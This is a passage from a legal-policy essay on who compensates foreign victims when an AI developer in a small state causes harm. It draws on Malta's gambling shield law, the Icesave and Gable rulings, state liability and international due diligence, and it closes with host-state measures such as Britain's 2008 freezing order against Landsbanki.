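| EU member state | Yes, without a special procedure, unless the developer proves a ground for refusal |
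| Iceland, Norway or Switzerland | Yes, under the Lugano Convention, after a local court declares the judgment enforceable |
| Liechtenstein | As a rule only under a treaty, and it has treaties with Austria and Switzerland |
| Singapore | Generally only if the developer was present in the other country or accepted its court's authority |
| United States | Depends on state law, which usually requires that the foreign court had proper authority over the developer |

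For a developer in Liechtenstein, most foreign victims would do better to sue in Liechtenstein from the start, however strong their case at home.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to close such gaps worldwide. It took effect between Ukraine and the EU (without Denmark) in September 2023, for Uruguay in 2024 and for the United Kingdom in 2025. Albania and Montenegro ratified it in 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 without ratifying it. At the end of 2025, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland were not parties. The Hague Conference publishes the current list of parties.

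Even between countries that have joined it, the convention would do little for the patient. It covers judgments about death, physical injury and damage to tangible property only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. A developer would reply that it trained and released the model at home, and that the attacker typed the commands in a second country. This rule excludes judgments for purely financial loss. The convention helps more when the developer defended the case abroad without disputing the court's authority, but a well-advised developer would dispute it at once.

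### Malta's law against foreign judgments

Brussels I offers the strongest enforcement rules available, but Malta, one of the EU's smallest members, has resisted them. It has licensed more than 300 online gambling operators, according to the law firm Ganado (2026). Players in Austria and Germany won court orders for the return of their losses because the operators had no licence in those countries. In June 2023 Malta added Article 56A to its Gaming Act. The article requires Maltese courts to refuse, on public policy grounds, to recognise or enforce any foreign judgment against a Maltese-licensed operator if the judgment treats as illegal a service that is lawful under Maltese law.

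That July, a lawyer advised Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian firm that financed players' claims, that no Maltese court could conceivably apply the new provision and that enforcement in Malta should take about six months. A Maltese court applied the provision within weeks. In February 2025 Malta's Court of Appeal refused to enforce two Austrian judgments, according to Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure*.

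The Malta Gaming Authority says that Article 56A creates no new ground for refusal and only writes down Malta's long-standing public policy. It also says that other states are unjustifiably restricting Maltese companies' freedom to provide services. Maltese judges have partly supported the authority's position. According to Malta Business Weekly's *Walls closing in on Bill 55*, a Maltese court refused on the day of the *Wunner* ruling to enforce an Austrian order that the operator Betway repay more than €83,000, and it relied on more than Article 56A. Repealing Article 56A might therefore not end the refusals.

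In June 2025 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings, the procedure for making a member state comply with EU law. In April 2026 Nicholas Emiliou, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, called the provision "manifestly incompatible" with Brussels I. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026), a court press release, he reasoned that a country cannot refuse a judgment because it thinks the foreign court misapplied EU law or because paying would damage an important industry. A week before his opinion, the court had ruled in another case that players may reclaim stakes from Maltese operators if their own country had banned the games, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026). A Maltese gambling licence is in principle valid only in Malta.

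Emiliou's opinion did not bind the court, which on 19 November declined to rule on Article 56A. The judges held that an Austrian court could decide Spielerschutz Sigma's negligence claim over the legal advice without knowing whether Malta's law was valid. Goldsmith (2026), in *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question*, quotes a lawyer who mentioned rumours that the dispute had been invented to get the question before the EU court. Halvorsen (2026), in *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law*, reports that the Commission's own case was still pending.

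Since May, a court in another EU state that is asked to freeze a debtor's bank accounts may treat Malta's law as evidence that the creditor's claim will be harder to enforce, according to iGamingCapital's *CJEU ruling could make it easier for EU players to freeze iGaming*. This helps creditors only if the company keeps money outside Malta.

A small state that wanted to protect an AI developer could copy this approach. Its legal argument would be weaker because the AI Act applies throughout the EU, whereas Malta could point to a licence and to differences between EU countries' gambling laws. But Malta's provision remains in force more than three years after its adoption, despite the Commission's case and an advocate general's clear opinion. In that time, an AI developer could move its assets or run out of money. If the developer were based outside the EU and the Lugano states, its victims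 would have no body like the Commission to complain to.

### When the developer cannot pay

Even if the home state enforces every judgment, an insolvent company cannot pay in full. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that this also weakens deterrence, because a company has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds what it owns.

If a developer based in the EU becomes insolvent, Regulation 2015/848 normally places the main proceedings in the country where it is run, and that country's law ranks its creditors. People with injury claims usually rank behind lenders with security over the company's property, and share what is left with suppliers and customers. The home state's parliament could put injury claims first, as Iceland's did with savers' claims, or it could favour local employees and the state's own tax office. A host state should check this ranking before its residents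 need to claim.

Some victims will also claim too late. The new directive gives people whose injuries emerge slowly up to 25 years to sue, but by then a liquidator may have distributed all the developer's assets and closed the company. Having several defendants helps, since a solvent firm that built the model into its own product may have to pay the whole amount. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm similarly lets victims claim from the developer of an earlier model on which the harmful one was based. Neither of the institute's bills requires a developer to hold insurance or set money aside.

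Article 8(5) of the directive addresses insolvency. It allows but does not require member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for victims who cannot collect, preferably without public money.

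## Asking the home state to pay

Once the developer's money has run out, the people it harmed and their governments may turn to the state where it is based. They can argue that a law requires that state to make sure victims are compensated, or that the state's supervisor broke EEA law and the state must cover the loss (state liability). A foreign government can also argue that the home state broke its duties to other countries under general international law (state responsibility). European courts have ruled on the first two arguments after the failures of a bank and an insurer, but not in a case about an AI developer.

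### Iceland in court

Iceland's guarantee fund missed its October 2009 deadline for paying Icesave savers the guaranteed minimum. In May 2010 the EFTA Surveillance Authority began proceedings against Iceland, and in December 2011 it took the case to the EFTA Court. On 28 January 2013 the court dismissed the case, *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland* (2013), and ordered the authority to pay Iceland's costs.

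The authority had asked for a single declaration that Iceland broke EEA law by failing to ensure that savers in Britain and the Netherlands received the minimum compensation in time. It gave three grounds. The first was that the 1994 directive on guarantee schemes itself obliged Iceland to bring about payment. The second combined the directive with Article 4 of the EEA Agreement, which bans discrimination by nationality, and the third relied on Article 4 alone.

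The British and Dutch governments and the European Commission supported the authority. The Commission had never before asked to intervene on the authority's side in the EFTA Court, according to *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes* (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013). Norway and Liechtenstein, which had the same duties as Iceland under the directive, argued that it did not automatically make states pay.

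### Why the directive did not oblige Iceland to pay

The first plea depended on whether Iceland had an obligation of result, meaning a duty to bring about an outcome. The judges noted that some directives require a state only to pass certain laws, others to work towards a general aim, and others to achieve a precise result by a fixed date. They went through each article of the directive in question to see which kind of duty it created.

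Article 3 required states to set up and officially recognise a guarantee scheme and to supervise it. Article 7 provided that schemes "shall stipulate" cover of 20,000 ECU, which the judges read as a duty on states to have national rules requiring that cover. Article 10 set time limits for payment, which the judges treated as procedural. The directive's only provision on a scheme that failed to pay let savers sue the scheme but gave them no claim against the state.

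The authority argued that the state had to pay as a last resort. The Commission, more gently, said a state could choose how to finance its scheme, for example by charging the surviving banks or letting the scheme take out a long-term loan, as long as savers got their money. Iceland replied that a state would have no real choice after a general collapse, because it would be the only one left to pay. The judges agreed with Iceland on this point, writing that after a crisis of that size a state could only guarantee a loan to the scheme or provide the money itself.

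The judges used recital 23 to work out how far the banks' duty went. Under that recital, banks should pay for the scheme without endangering the banking system. When one bank fails and the fund is too small, the remaining banks make up the difference. If nearly all the banks fail, charging the rest for everything would bring them down too, so the banks' duty to contribute is limited. The directive contained almost nothing about who pays beyond that limit.

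The judges also looked at the Commission's 2010 assessment of possible reforms, written after the crisis. The largest failure the Commission considered there was that of a bank with 7.25% of the deposits that schemes covered, and it recommended funds of about 2% of those deposits. If the Commission, even with hindsight, did not expect schemes to survive a collapse like Iceland's, the legislators of 1994 had hardly promised that they would.

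The authority also argued that Iceland had lost the protection from liability in recital 24 because its scheme had not ensured that depositors were compensated. The judges replied that the directive's conditions for that protection required only limited funding from the banks. They read the recital as a safeguard against "an excessive shifting to the State" of the costs of a major bank failure, which supported Iceland's case.

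The judges also gave two economic reasons, one of which concerned competition. The directive let a state exempt a bank from the scheme if the bank belonged to an equivalent system of protection, but that system could not be a state guarantee, because a guarantee would give the bank an unfair advantage. A compulsory state backstop would have a similar effect, so the judges thought the legislators would have said so in the directive if they had wanted one.

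The other reason was moral hazard, which means that people tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Quoting the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the judges argued that a state which paid the scheme's debts would free the banks from a cost they were supposed to carry. This is a fair description of the banks' incentives, but it leaves out the government's. A duty to pay also gives a state a reason to supervise strictly.

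Moral hazard would matter less in an AI case, at least among the victims. Icesave's savers chose an account with an unusually high interest rate, whereas the patients in the hospital example made no such choice. A free state guarantee would still reduce the developer's incentive to be careful.

The judges limited their conclusion to "a systemic crisis of the magnitude experienced in Iceland". They did not say how large a crisis must be to count as systemic. Iceland might have lost if a single savings bank had failed and the deposit guarantee fund had still not paid. The distinction would be hard to apply to a compensation fund for AI accidents in a small state, because the fund might have only one large member, whose failure would empty it.

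Iceland had also pleaded *force majeure*, arguing that events beyond its control had made payment impossible. The judges did not need to decide that argument because Iceland had no duty to pay. The British and Dutch governments had answered that a state in such difficulty must at least notify the authority and propose a solution, which Iceland had not done. An official whose state faces a bill it cannot pay should do both early.

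### "Member States shall ensure"

The EU changed Article 7 in March 2009, five months after Landsbanki failed. The judges compared the two versions in paragraphs 138 to 141 of the judgment, the most important paragraphs for anyone relying on a later law.

| | Wording of Article 7(1) | What the judges concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | "Deposit-guarantee schemes shall stipulate" cover of 20,000 ECU | States must have rules that require this cover |
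| 2009 | "Member States shall ensure" cover of at least €50,000 | States appear to have a duty to ensure the cover; its limits in a large crisis are undecided |

The new version did not apply to Iceland, because it came too late and was not yet part of the EEA Agreement. But the judges used it to interpret the old one. They reasoned that if the legislators had to change the text substantially to extend states' duties beyond setting up an effective framework, the old text had not imposed those further duties.

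The judges did not decide whether the new duty holds in a banking crisis of any size, writing only that this "would require further assessment". The plain meaning of "ensure" favours savers, because a state that leaves them unpaid has not ensured that they are paid. When the EU replaced the directive in 2014, it kept this wording, with cover of €100,000, but it also kept, almost word for word, the recital that protects states from liability. The judges had relied on that recital in Iceland's favour, so a government could still argue that it has done its duty by setting up a properly funded scheme.

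### Why the discrimination pleas failed

The authority's other two pleas concerned Iceland's decision to move domestic deposits to a new bank while leaving Icesave's in the old one.

Under the second plea, the authority argued that the directive required equal treatment of savers at home and abroad. The judges accepted that the guarantee fund had to treat them alike, but the fund had paid nobody. The new bank had all the domestic deposits by 22 October 2008, five days before the declaration that obliged the fund to pay Landsbanki's customers. Domestic deposits had never become "unavailable" as the directive defined it, so its protection never applied to them. A home state could repeat this sequence by using public money to rescue its own residents before the compensation scheme begins to operate.

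The third plea, which relied on Article 4 alone, came closer to succeeding. The judges accepted that Icesave customers abroad and Landsbanki's customers in Iceland were in comparable situations when the transfer took place, which would normally require a government to justify treating them differently. However, the authority complained only that Icesave savers had not received the minimum. It had expressly stated that it was not complaining about Iceland's failure to move the foreign deposits to the new bank.

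This narrowing made the plea illogical. Customers in Iceland had kept their full deposits, so paying foreign savers about €20,000 each would not have made the two groups equal. A ban on discrimination requires equal treatment, so the judges could not derive from it a duty to pay a fixed sum.

The judges added that even a differently worded plea would have faced an obstacle, because states have wide discretion over economic policy in a proven systemic crisis. Iceland had already argued that its actions were justified by the need to keep its domestic banking system working. It also doubted that its residents were better off, since exchange controls had locked them into a falling currency while Icesave savers stood to recover pounds and euros.

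The authority may have had good reason to be cautious, since nobody had shown that Iceland could have moved the foreign deposits too. But a host state should choose its claim carefully. If a home state paid the full medical costs of its own residents after an AI accident and nothing to patients abroad, the foreign patients would do better in an EEA court to demand the same payment than a minimum set by another law.

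### Critics of the judgment

Sanchez-Graells, in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, objected that the judgment lets a state comply formally by setting up a scheme that is plainly too small, then refuse all responsibility when it fails. He criticised the judges for not asking whether Iceland's measures had been suitable or sufficient. He also doubted that the 2009 wording would help savers, because the judges had written so broadly about systemic crises and he thought serious banking crises were now likely to be systemic.

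Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir in effect answered the first objection. They argued that a state can be liable for failing to achieve a result only if the law sets that result clearly, and that the 1994 directive did not specify what should happen in a systemic crisis. The application before the judges was also narrow. The authority had asked for a declaration about unpaid compensation, not one that Iceland had set the fund's contributions too low, and the directive did not define adequate funding.

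The same two authors criticised the legislators, however. They doubted that the directive had ever suited banks from small states that took deposits on a large scale in bigger countries. Hardly any scheme in the EU could have coped with even a medium-sized failure, and they thought a Europe-wide scheme was the only sensible answer. It seems fairer to criticise the legislators than the court, because reading a state guarantee into the directive would have imposed a debt on Iceland that no parliament had knowingly accepted.

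The judgment binds only Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its reasoning may influence the EU's Court of Justice, which has not had to decide the question. Iceland will stay under the EFTA Court for now because its voters rejected a return to EU accession talks on 29 August 2026, by 52.84% to 47.16% (Somauroo, 2026, *Between the Two Pillars*).

### Suing the state over poor supervision

The judges in the Icesave case expressly left aside whether individuals could claim damages from Iceland for a breach of EEA law. That is a separate claim, which the injured person brings in the state's own courts. The EFTA Court's *Principle of State Liability Extends to Breaches of EEA Law* (2025) restates its three conditions:

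1. the rule that the state broke must be intended to give rights to individuals or businesses;
2. the breach must be sufficiently serious;
3. the breach must have directly caused the claimant's loss.

Where a rule leaves the authorities discretion, a breach is serious enough only if they manifestly and gravely disregarded its limits. An EEA state may also have to compensate a developer's victims if its highest court manifestly breaks EEA law, for example by refusing them a remedy that EEA law clearly gives them.

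Depositors sue supervisors after most bank failures in Europe, according to Michel Tison's *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor’s liability after Peter Paul* (2005). These claims usually fail on the first condition, because a supervisor can have a clear duty to watch a company even though the people who rely on that duty have no right to enforce it.

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Paul and Others* (2004). The German authorities licensed BVH Bank in 1987 although it belonged to no guarantee scheme. The bank tried for years to join one but never met the conditions. The supervisor examined it in 1991, 1995 and 1997 before filing for its bankruptcy. Peter Paul and two other depositors together lost about 300,000 German marks. Germany should have put the 1994 directive on deposit guarantees into national law by July 1995 but took until 1998. For that delay, the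 regional court in Bonn ordered it to pay each of the three the equivalent of €20,000, which covered about two-fifths of their combined losses. They sued for the rest, arguing that a competent supervisor would have acted sooner.

Under German law, the banking supervisor worked only in the public interest, so individuals could not claim damages from it. The Court of Justice found that EU law allowed this rule. The banking directives listed the protection of depositors among their aims, but no provision gave depositors a right to good supervision. The single banking licence did not require such a right, and several states excluded it because supervisors must weigh many interests, including the stability of the whole financial system. Depositors were also due the guaranteed minimum, even when poor supervision had caused a bank's failure.

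AI victims could use that last reason to argue that Paul does not apply to them. The court's answer was conditional on depositors actually receiving the compensation the directive prescribes, and no comparable minimum exists for people harmed by an AI system. The EFTA Court's ruling on Gable makes this argument difficult.

### Claimants who were not policyholders

Gable, the failed Liechtenstein insurer, had covered French builders, who are liable for defects for ten years under French law. The building owner's insurer must pay for the repairs within 60 or 90 days, before anyone has settled who was at fault, and then recovers the money from the responsible builder's insurer. SMA and an associated company, the French insurers that sued the Liechtenstein supervisor, could not recover what Gable's customers owed them.

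The French insurers alleged that the supervisor had not properly checked Gable's capital and reserves, had failed to warn the French authorities, and had let people outside Liechtenstein run the company in practice. The supervisor called these allegations unfounded. When the case reached the EFTA Court in 2020, the Liechtenstein courts had not yet examined the evidence, because they first had to decide whether the insurers could sue.

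The EFTA Court found that the French insurers could not rely on state liability. The EU's insurance directive requires states to give supervisors the means to protect "policy holders and beneficiaries". The insurers were neither, because they had no contract with Gable and nobody had taken out a Gable policy for their benefit. The duty to consider financial stability served the public in general. The claim therefore failed on the first condition, and the court did not consider whether Liechtenstein had supervised Gable badly.

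Most people harmed by an AI system would be in the same position as the French insurers. The patient whose operation the hospital cancelled never dealt with the developer and may never have heard of it. A subscriber looks more like a policyholder, but a subscriber's claim might also fail. The EFTA Court did not decide whether Gable's own policyholders could sue the supervisor, and the Paul ruling went against the failed bank's customers.

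Patients have one advantage over insurers, since legislators often pass safety laws to protect people's health, but a 2017 case suggests that this may not be enough. A German woman with defective breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the private body that had checked the French manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice accepted that EU law required the checks in order to protect patients, but found that this did not by itself entitle them to damages from the checking body. It left the conditions for liability to national law. The EFTA Court cited that case when it rejected the French insurers' claim.

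Claimants do better when the state has broken a precise rule. When the Bulgarian bank KTB ran into trouble in 2014, the 1994 directive as amended gave the Bulgarian central bank five working days to determine that deposits were unavailable, which would have triggered payment by the guarantee fund, but the central bank took months. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the deadline gave depositors rights and that missing it could be a breach serious enough for the state to be liable. In a later case about the same bank, the Court added that people harmed could rely on a recommendation of the European Banking Authority to show that the state had broken EU law.

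For AI, a claim about a missed deadline or an ignored incident report therefore has a better chance than one about general laxity, provided the rule protects individuals. No court has decided which duties in the AI Act protect individuals.

In the EU, the claimant may also be suing the wrong defendant, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models and the developer's home state can usually reply that the failure was not its own. The victim could seek damages from the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but the Court of Justice applies much the same conditions to those claims. The home state can still be liable for failing in its own duties. If it is late putting the product liability directive into national law, for example, it may owe damages to people who lose compensation as a result, as Germany did to Paul.

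### The later Gable cases

Other rulings on Gable's insolvency decided who gets paid first, which can matter more to victims than a claim against the state. EEA law requires states to rank "insurance claims" ahead of other claims when an insurer fails. In its first Gable ruling, in March 2020, the EFTA Court held that a bankrupt insurer must keep handling claims for events that happened before its insolvency, even if their exact value is not yet known (MLex, *Gable Insurance claims can be treated if event took place before insolvency*, 2020). Gable's liquidators said policyholders seeking refunds of unused premiums were likely to end up "empty-handed" (Dewsall, *FSCS 'working with' Gable liquidators after premium refunds court ruling*).

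Two rulings in 2025 concerned people who had taken over someone else's claim. Norwegian policyholders had transferred their claims to Söderberg & Partners, the broker that arranged their insurance, and Gable's estate disputed the broker's right to priority. The EFTA Court's *Priority of Assigned Insurance Claims in Winding-Up Proceedings* (2025) reports that the claims kept their rank, because a transfer lets customers get money immediately without waiting for the insolvency to end.

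The other case came from the French insurer Aréas Dommages, which had taken over its claim by subrogation, under which someone who pays a victim acquires the victim's rights by law. According to Gable Insurance's *Written Observations* (2025), Aréas had stepped into the place of an injured party who could sue Gable directly. The Liechtenstein court asked for guidance because the 2021 ruling had not expressly dealt with subrogation, according to the European Commission's *Written Observations* (2025). In November, the EFTA Court held in *Aréas Dommages v Gable Insurance AG in Konkurs* (2025) that such a claim keeps its priority. Legal costs share that priority only if the right to recover them comes directly from the insurance contract.

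A host state that pays AI victims first would want to take over their claims in the developer's insolvency with the same priority. Britain and the Netherlands recovered their Icesave money this way. But AI victims have no priority to pass on, because no EEA rule ranks their claims ahead of those of the developer's other creditors. Victims could also spend a great deal on technical experts to prove what an AI system did, and the Aréas ruling suggests that such costs may rank lower even where the claim itself has priority.

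### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

General international law applies between any two countries, including when the home state is outside Europe. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. A state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation through conduct that the law treats as its own. It must then stop the breach and repair the damage.

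The conduct of a government, parliament, court or army counts as the state's. A private company's conduct counts only in special cases, such as when it exercises public powers, acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or does something that the state later adopts as its own. Licensing and taxing a company are not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' crimes as American acts, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. A state that gave an AI developer cheap land and tax relief would be much further from control.

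A home state's responsibility may change when the state is itself the developer. The government research institute in Abu Dhabi that trains the Falcon models might count as part of the state, depending on its legal status and powers. If a state's intelligence service directed a private company to use the company's model to attack a foreign hospital, the attack would count as an act of the state.

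### What due diligence requires

A claimant will usually have to argue that the home state itself failed to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to another country. The duty to take such steps is called due diligence. An early case involved the warship *Alabama*, which a private shipyard near Liverpool built in 1862 for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The American envoy warned the British government, but it acted too late to stop the ship, which went on to destroy dozens of merchant vessels. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold.

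The tribunal rejected the argument that British law had given the government too little power to act. That reasoning would count against a home state that has passed no AI law. But the case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the two governments had agreed by treaty to judge Britain by due diligence, and the rules concerned neutrality in war.

The ICJ has since applied similar duties without such an agreement. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for the deaths of more than 40 British sailors whose ships hit mines in the Corfu Channel. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court inferred that it must have known about them, and it had given no warning. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court said that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private companies.

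Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so harm alone does not prove a breach. A home state owes nothing for an accident if it had a competent supervisor that used its powers. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay should have informed Argentina before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved Uruguay failed to control pollution. The court declared that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform, but awarded Argentina no compensation.

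States disagree about whether the duty covers harm done through computers. The Netherlands, France and Germany have said it does, while the United Kingdom and Israel have doubted that any binding rule exists. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm apply only to activities that may cause significant harm through their "physical consequences". The commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, so the articles would not cover losses like Icesave's. The deaths of hospital patients are physical, but a court would have to accept that harm can travel through a computer network the way fumes or polluted water do. Money lost to AI-assisted fraud would probably not qualify.

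### Whether a small state may do less

If a state's duty depended on its means, a tiny home state could answer that it had done all it could. Nauru, a country of about 10,000 people, prompted a ruling on nearly this point. In 2008 it sponsored a company that wanted to explore the deep seabed, and it later worried about liabilities it could never pay. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion.

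The chamber answered in 2011 that sponsoring states had a duty of due diligence and that their general duties were the same for rich and poor countries. If poor countries had lighter duties, companies would settle in sponsoring states "of convenience", much as ships sail under flags of convenience. The chamber also held that a state which has taken the necessary measures is not liable for damage caused by a company it sponsors, even if the company cannot pay. It recognised that this could leave victims without full compensation and suggested a trust fund.

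This opinion interpreted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which companies need a state sponsor. In general international law, a state's capacity matters more. The International Law Commission accepted in 2001 that a state's economic level affects what others can expect of it, but it did not accept that poverty excuses a state altogether. Every state still owes some minimum of rules, staff and monitoring.

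Most small states that might plausibly be home to an AI developer are rich, so they would gain little from this flexibility. A shortage of specialists would be a poor excuse for a state that invited the developer, because it could have hired foreign experts, made the developer pay for outside inspections, or limited what the developer could do on its territory. The chamber's concern about states of convenience fits this case well, although no court has applied it to AI.

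### The climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate duties, its fullest recent treatment of harm that private companies cause across borders. The court held that every state must use the means available to it to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to the climate. A state can therefore be responsible for failing to regulate companies' emissions, even though the emissions do not count as the state's conduct. The standard is strict because the danger is grave, and it is stricter for states with greater capacity.

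The court also addressed the objection that nobody can trace a particular loss to one country's emissions. It kept the usual test, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the damage, but held that claimants could meet it, case by case, with scientific evidence. This will be useful to lawyers for AI victims, who will also have to separate one cause from several others.

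The opinion is not binding, and its relevance to AI is limited. The court was interpreting a customary duty to protect the environment, which it has recognised for decades, and it could draw on several climate treaties and a large body of agreed science. AI has no comparable treaty and no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The opinion shows how the court would probably reason if it accepted that a duty existed, but an AI home state would dispute that it had such a duty.

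### The 2006 principles on compensation

Due diligence leaves victims with nothing when the home state was careful and the developer is insolvent. The International Law Commission addressed this in 2006, in its principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities. These concern harm that crosses borders even though nobody broke international law. Principle 4 recommends that the state where the activity takes place should:

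- make the operator liable without proof of fault;
- require the operator to have insurance or other financial security;
- where appropriate, require the industry to set up a national fund;
- ensure that additional money is available if all this is not enough.

Other principles recommend that the state warn the countries affected and give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own residents.

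If states followed these principles, they would close most of the gap between an AI developer's assets and the harm it did. But the commission wrote "should" throughout, and the UN General Assembly only took note of the text and commended it to governments. According to the commission's commentary, even the recommendation to ensure additional money does not oblige a state to set up a government fund. A host state cannot sue on the principles, but it can cite them in negotiations as a statement of what experts from many countries considered fair, and it can check how many of the four steps the home state has taken. The steps are binding only under treaties that states have accepted for particular industries, such as nuclear power.

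### What a claimant state would have to prove

Suppose the government of the country with the attacked hospitals brings a claim against the developer's home state.

| It must show | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| A court or tribunal that both states have accepted | Depends on the home state |
| Serious harm of a kind that the duty covers | Likely for deaths and injuries, doubtful for purely financial losses |
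| That the home state knew of the danger or should have known | Incident reports, the developer's own warnings, letters from other supervisors |
| That it did less than a reasonable state with its means would have done | Missing laws, unused powers, unanswered warnings |
| That this failure caused the damage | Difficult, because a criminal in another country carried out the attack |
| The amount of the damage | Hospital and medical records |

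Many claims would fail because no international court would have jurisdiction. Austria, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, with conditions, for disputes with states that have done the same. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States have not, so a claimant would need their consent or a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. EU members may not take disputes about EU law to an outside court. If the claimant state acts on behalf of injured citizens, those citizens must normally have tried the home state's courts first.

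Evidence of what the home government knew is the easiest part of a claim for a host state to prepare. If the host state sent a dated letter about an AI model, with evidence attached, the home government would find it hard to say later that it had not known. The reply would be evidence too, especially if it was as reassuring as the Icelandic supervisor's letter about Landsbanki.

Causation is likely to decide the case. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Bosnia could establish the breach without proving that Serbian action would have succeeded, but it needed that proof to obtain compensation. The court found that success was not sufficiently certain and awarded none. The hospitals' government would face the same difficulty. It would have to show that proper supervision would have changed the model or kept it off the market, and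 that the attacker could not simply have used another developer's system. The best evidence on the second point would be test results comparing the model with its competitors at the time of the attack.

A claimant that meets all these requirements may still recover only part of its loss. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the damage it did during its war and occupation there from 1998 to 2003. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion, but the court found much of the damage insufficiently documented.

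## What a host state can do without the home state

A host state can protect its people without suing the home state or waiting for it to act. It can demand information from a foreign company, make the company appoint a local representative or set up a subsidiary with its own capital, restrict its service, or freeze its assets. In October 2008 Britain tried two of these measures against Landsbanki within five days.

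### Britain's notice and freezing order

The Basel texts made the host authority primarily responsible for a branch's liquidity. On Friday 3 October 2008 the British supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, used this power to serve Landsbanki with a supervisory notice, which does not require court approval. The notice required the bank to hold more cash in Britain against its Icesave deposits, reduce those deposits and stop advertising for more. The following Monday, Landsbanki could not find the £200 million it needed to keep the London branch open.

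The notice would have helped savers more in the spring, when Landsbanki could probably have met some of its terms. The supervisor spent those months trying to persuade the bank to move the accounts to a subsidiary. The supervisor had reason to be cautious, because news of a formal order can start the bank run it is meant to prevent, but waiting risks leaving the company with no money to bring into the country.

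The Treasury went further at 10 a.m. on 8 October, when it made an order freezing Landsbanki's money in the United Kingdom. The order took effect ten minutes later, and Parliament approved it on 28 October. The Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, but this part of the Act does not require any suspicion of terrorism. The Treasury must reasonably believe that a foreign government or someone resident abroad has acted, or is likely to act, "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy", or threatens the life or property of people in Britain.

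The Treasury told a parliamentary committee that it mainly wanted to stop money flowing from the London branch back to Iceland. This concern was reasonable, because the branch had been sending most of its deposits out of Britain for two years. The Treasury also feared that Iceland's emergency law would put British creditors at a disadvantage, but this turned out to be wrong for savers, whom the law put first.

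The order kept the branch's remaining assets in Britain, but it did not pay anyone or give British savers a special claim on those assets. Under EEA law, the home state winds up a bank and all its branches together. When the Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009, the assets were still part of the estate that Icelanders were administering.

The harm to Iceland went well beyond the bank. The Treasury's website listed Landsbanki under financial sanctions alongside al-Qaeda, and foreign banks became wary of handling payments for Icelandic companies with no connection to Icesave. More than 80,000 people signed a petition protesting that Icelanders were not terrorists. This anger is unlikely to have helped Britain, which was asking Iceland's taxpayers to guarantee a large debt at the time.

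### Subsidiaries and stricter rules for branches

In a March 2009 review of the financial crisis, Adair Turner, chairman of the UK's Financial Services Authority, argued that Europe needed either stronger national powers over foreign banks' branches or more supervision at the European level. The euro area later made the ECB the supervisor of its largest banks, while several countries outside the euro area strengthened their national powers over branches.

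In 2014 the Bank of England's supervisory arm announced that branches of banks from outside the EEA should take only minimal deposits from ordinary savers, and that a bank wanting more should set up a subsidiary. This policy would not have stopped Icesave, because Iceland is in the EEA and the EEA's passport rules overrode the policy until Britain left the single market. Since July 2016 the United States has made the largest foreign banks put their American subsidiaries under one American holding company with its own capital. Singapore requires foreign banks with a large retail business there to run it through a local company. New Zealand decided in 2023 to confine foreign branches to wholesale customers, such as companies and institutions, and to cap each branch's size.

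In 2024 the EU adopted its own rules for branches of banks from outside the EEA, and most of them are due to apply from 11 January 2027. A foreign bank that wants to take deposits or lend in a member state will generally need a licensed branch there, and the licence will be valid only in that state. Branches with at least €5 billion in assets or more than €50 million in retail deposits face stricter rules. They must set aside capital worth at least 2.5% of their liabilities and enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Supervisors can order a branch to become a subsidiary if its failure would threaten the financial system.

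A branch as large as Icesave, with about €6 billion in deposits, would have to set aside about €150 million. That would not repay its savers, but a bank that could not find the money would reveal its weakness earlier. These rules still do not cover branches of banks from other EEA states.

Banks object that such walls weaken the whole group. Suppose a group has subsidiaries in two countries, and each could lose €8 billion in a bad year, though never both in the same year. If the group can move money freely, €8 billion at the parent covers either loss. If each host state insists on its own capital, the group needs €16 billion. A group with €10 billion, split equally, would lose a subsidiary in a bad year despite having enough money overall to save it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund studied 25 large European banking groups in 2010 and found that strict walls would substantially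 increase the capital the groups needed.

The objection holds only if the parent would send the money, which host states had good reason to doubt after 2008. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, moved its London company's cash to New York every evening, so when the parent failed that September, the London company had almost nothing left to pay its staff and customers. A subsidiary therefore protects a host state only if the money stays in the subsidiary.

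### The Medicare breach

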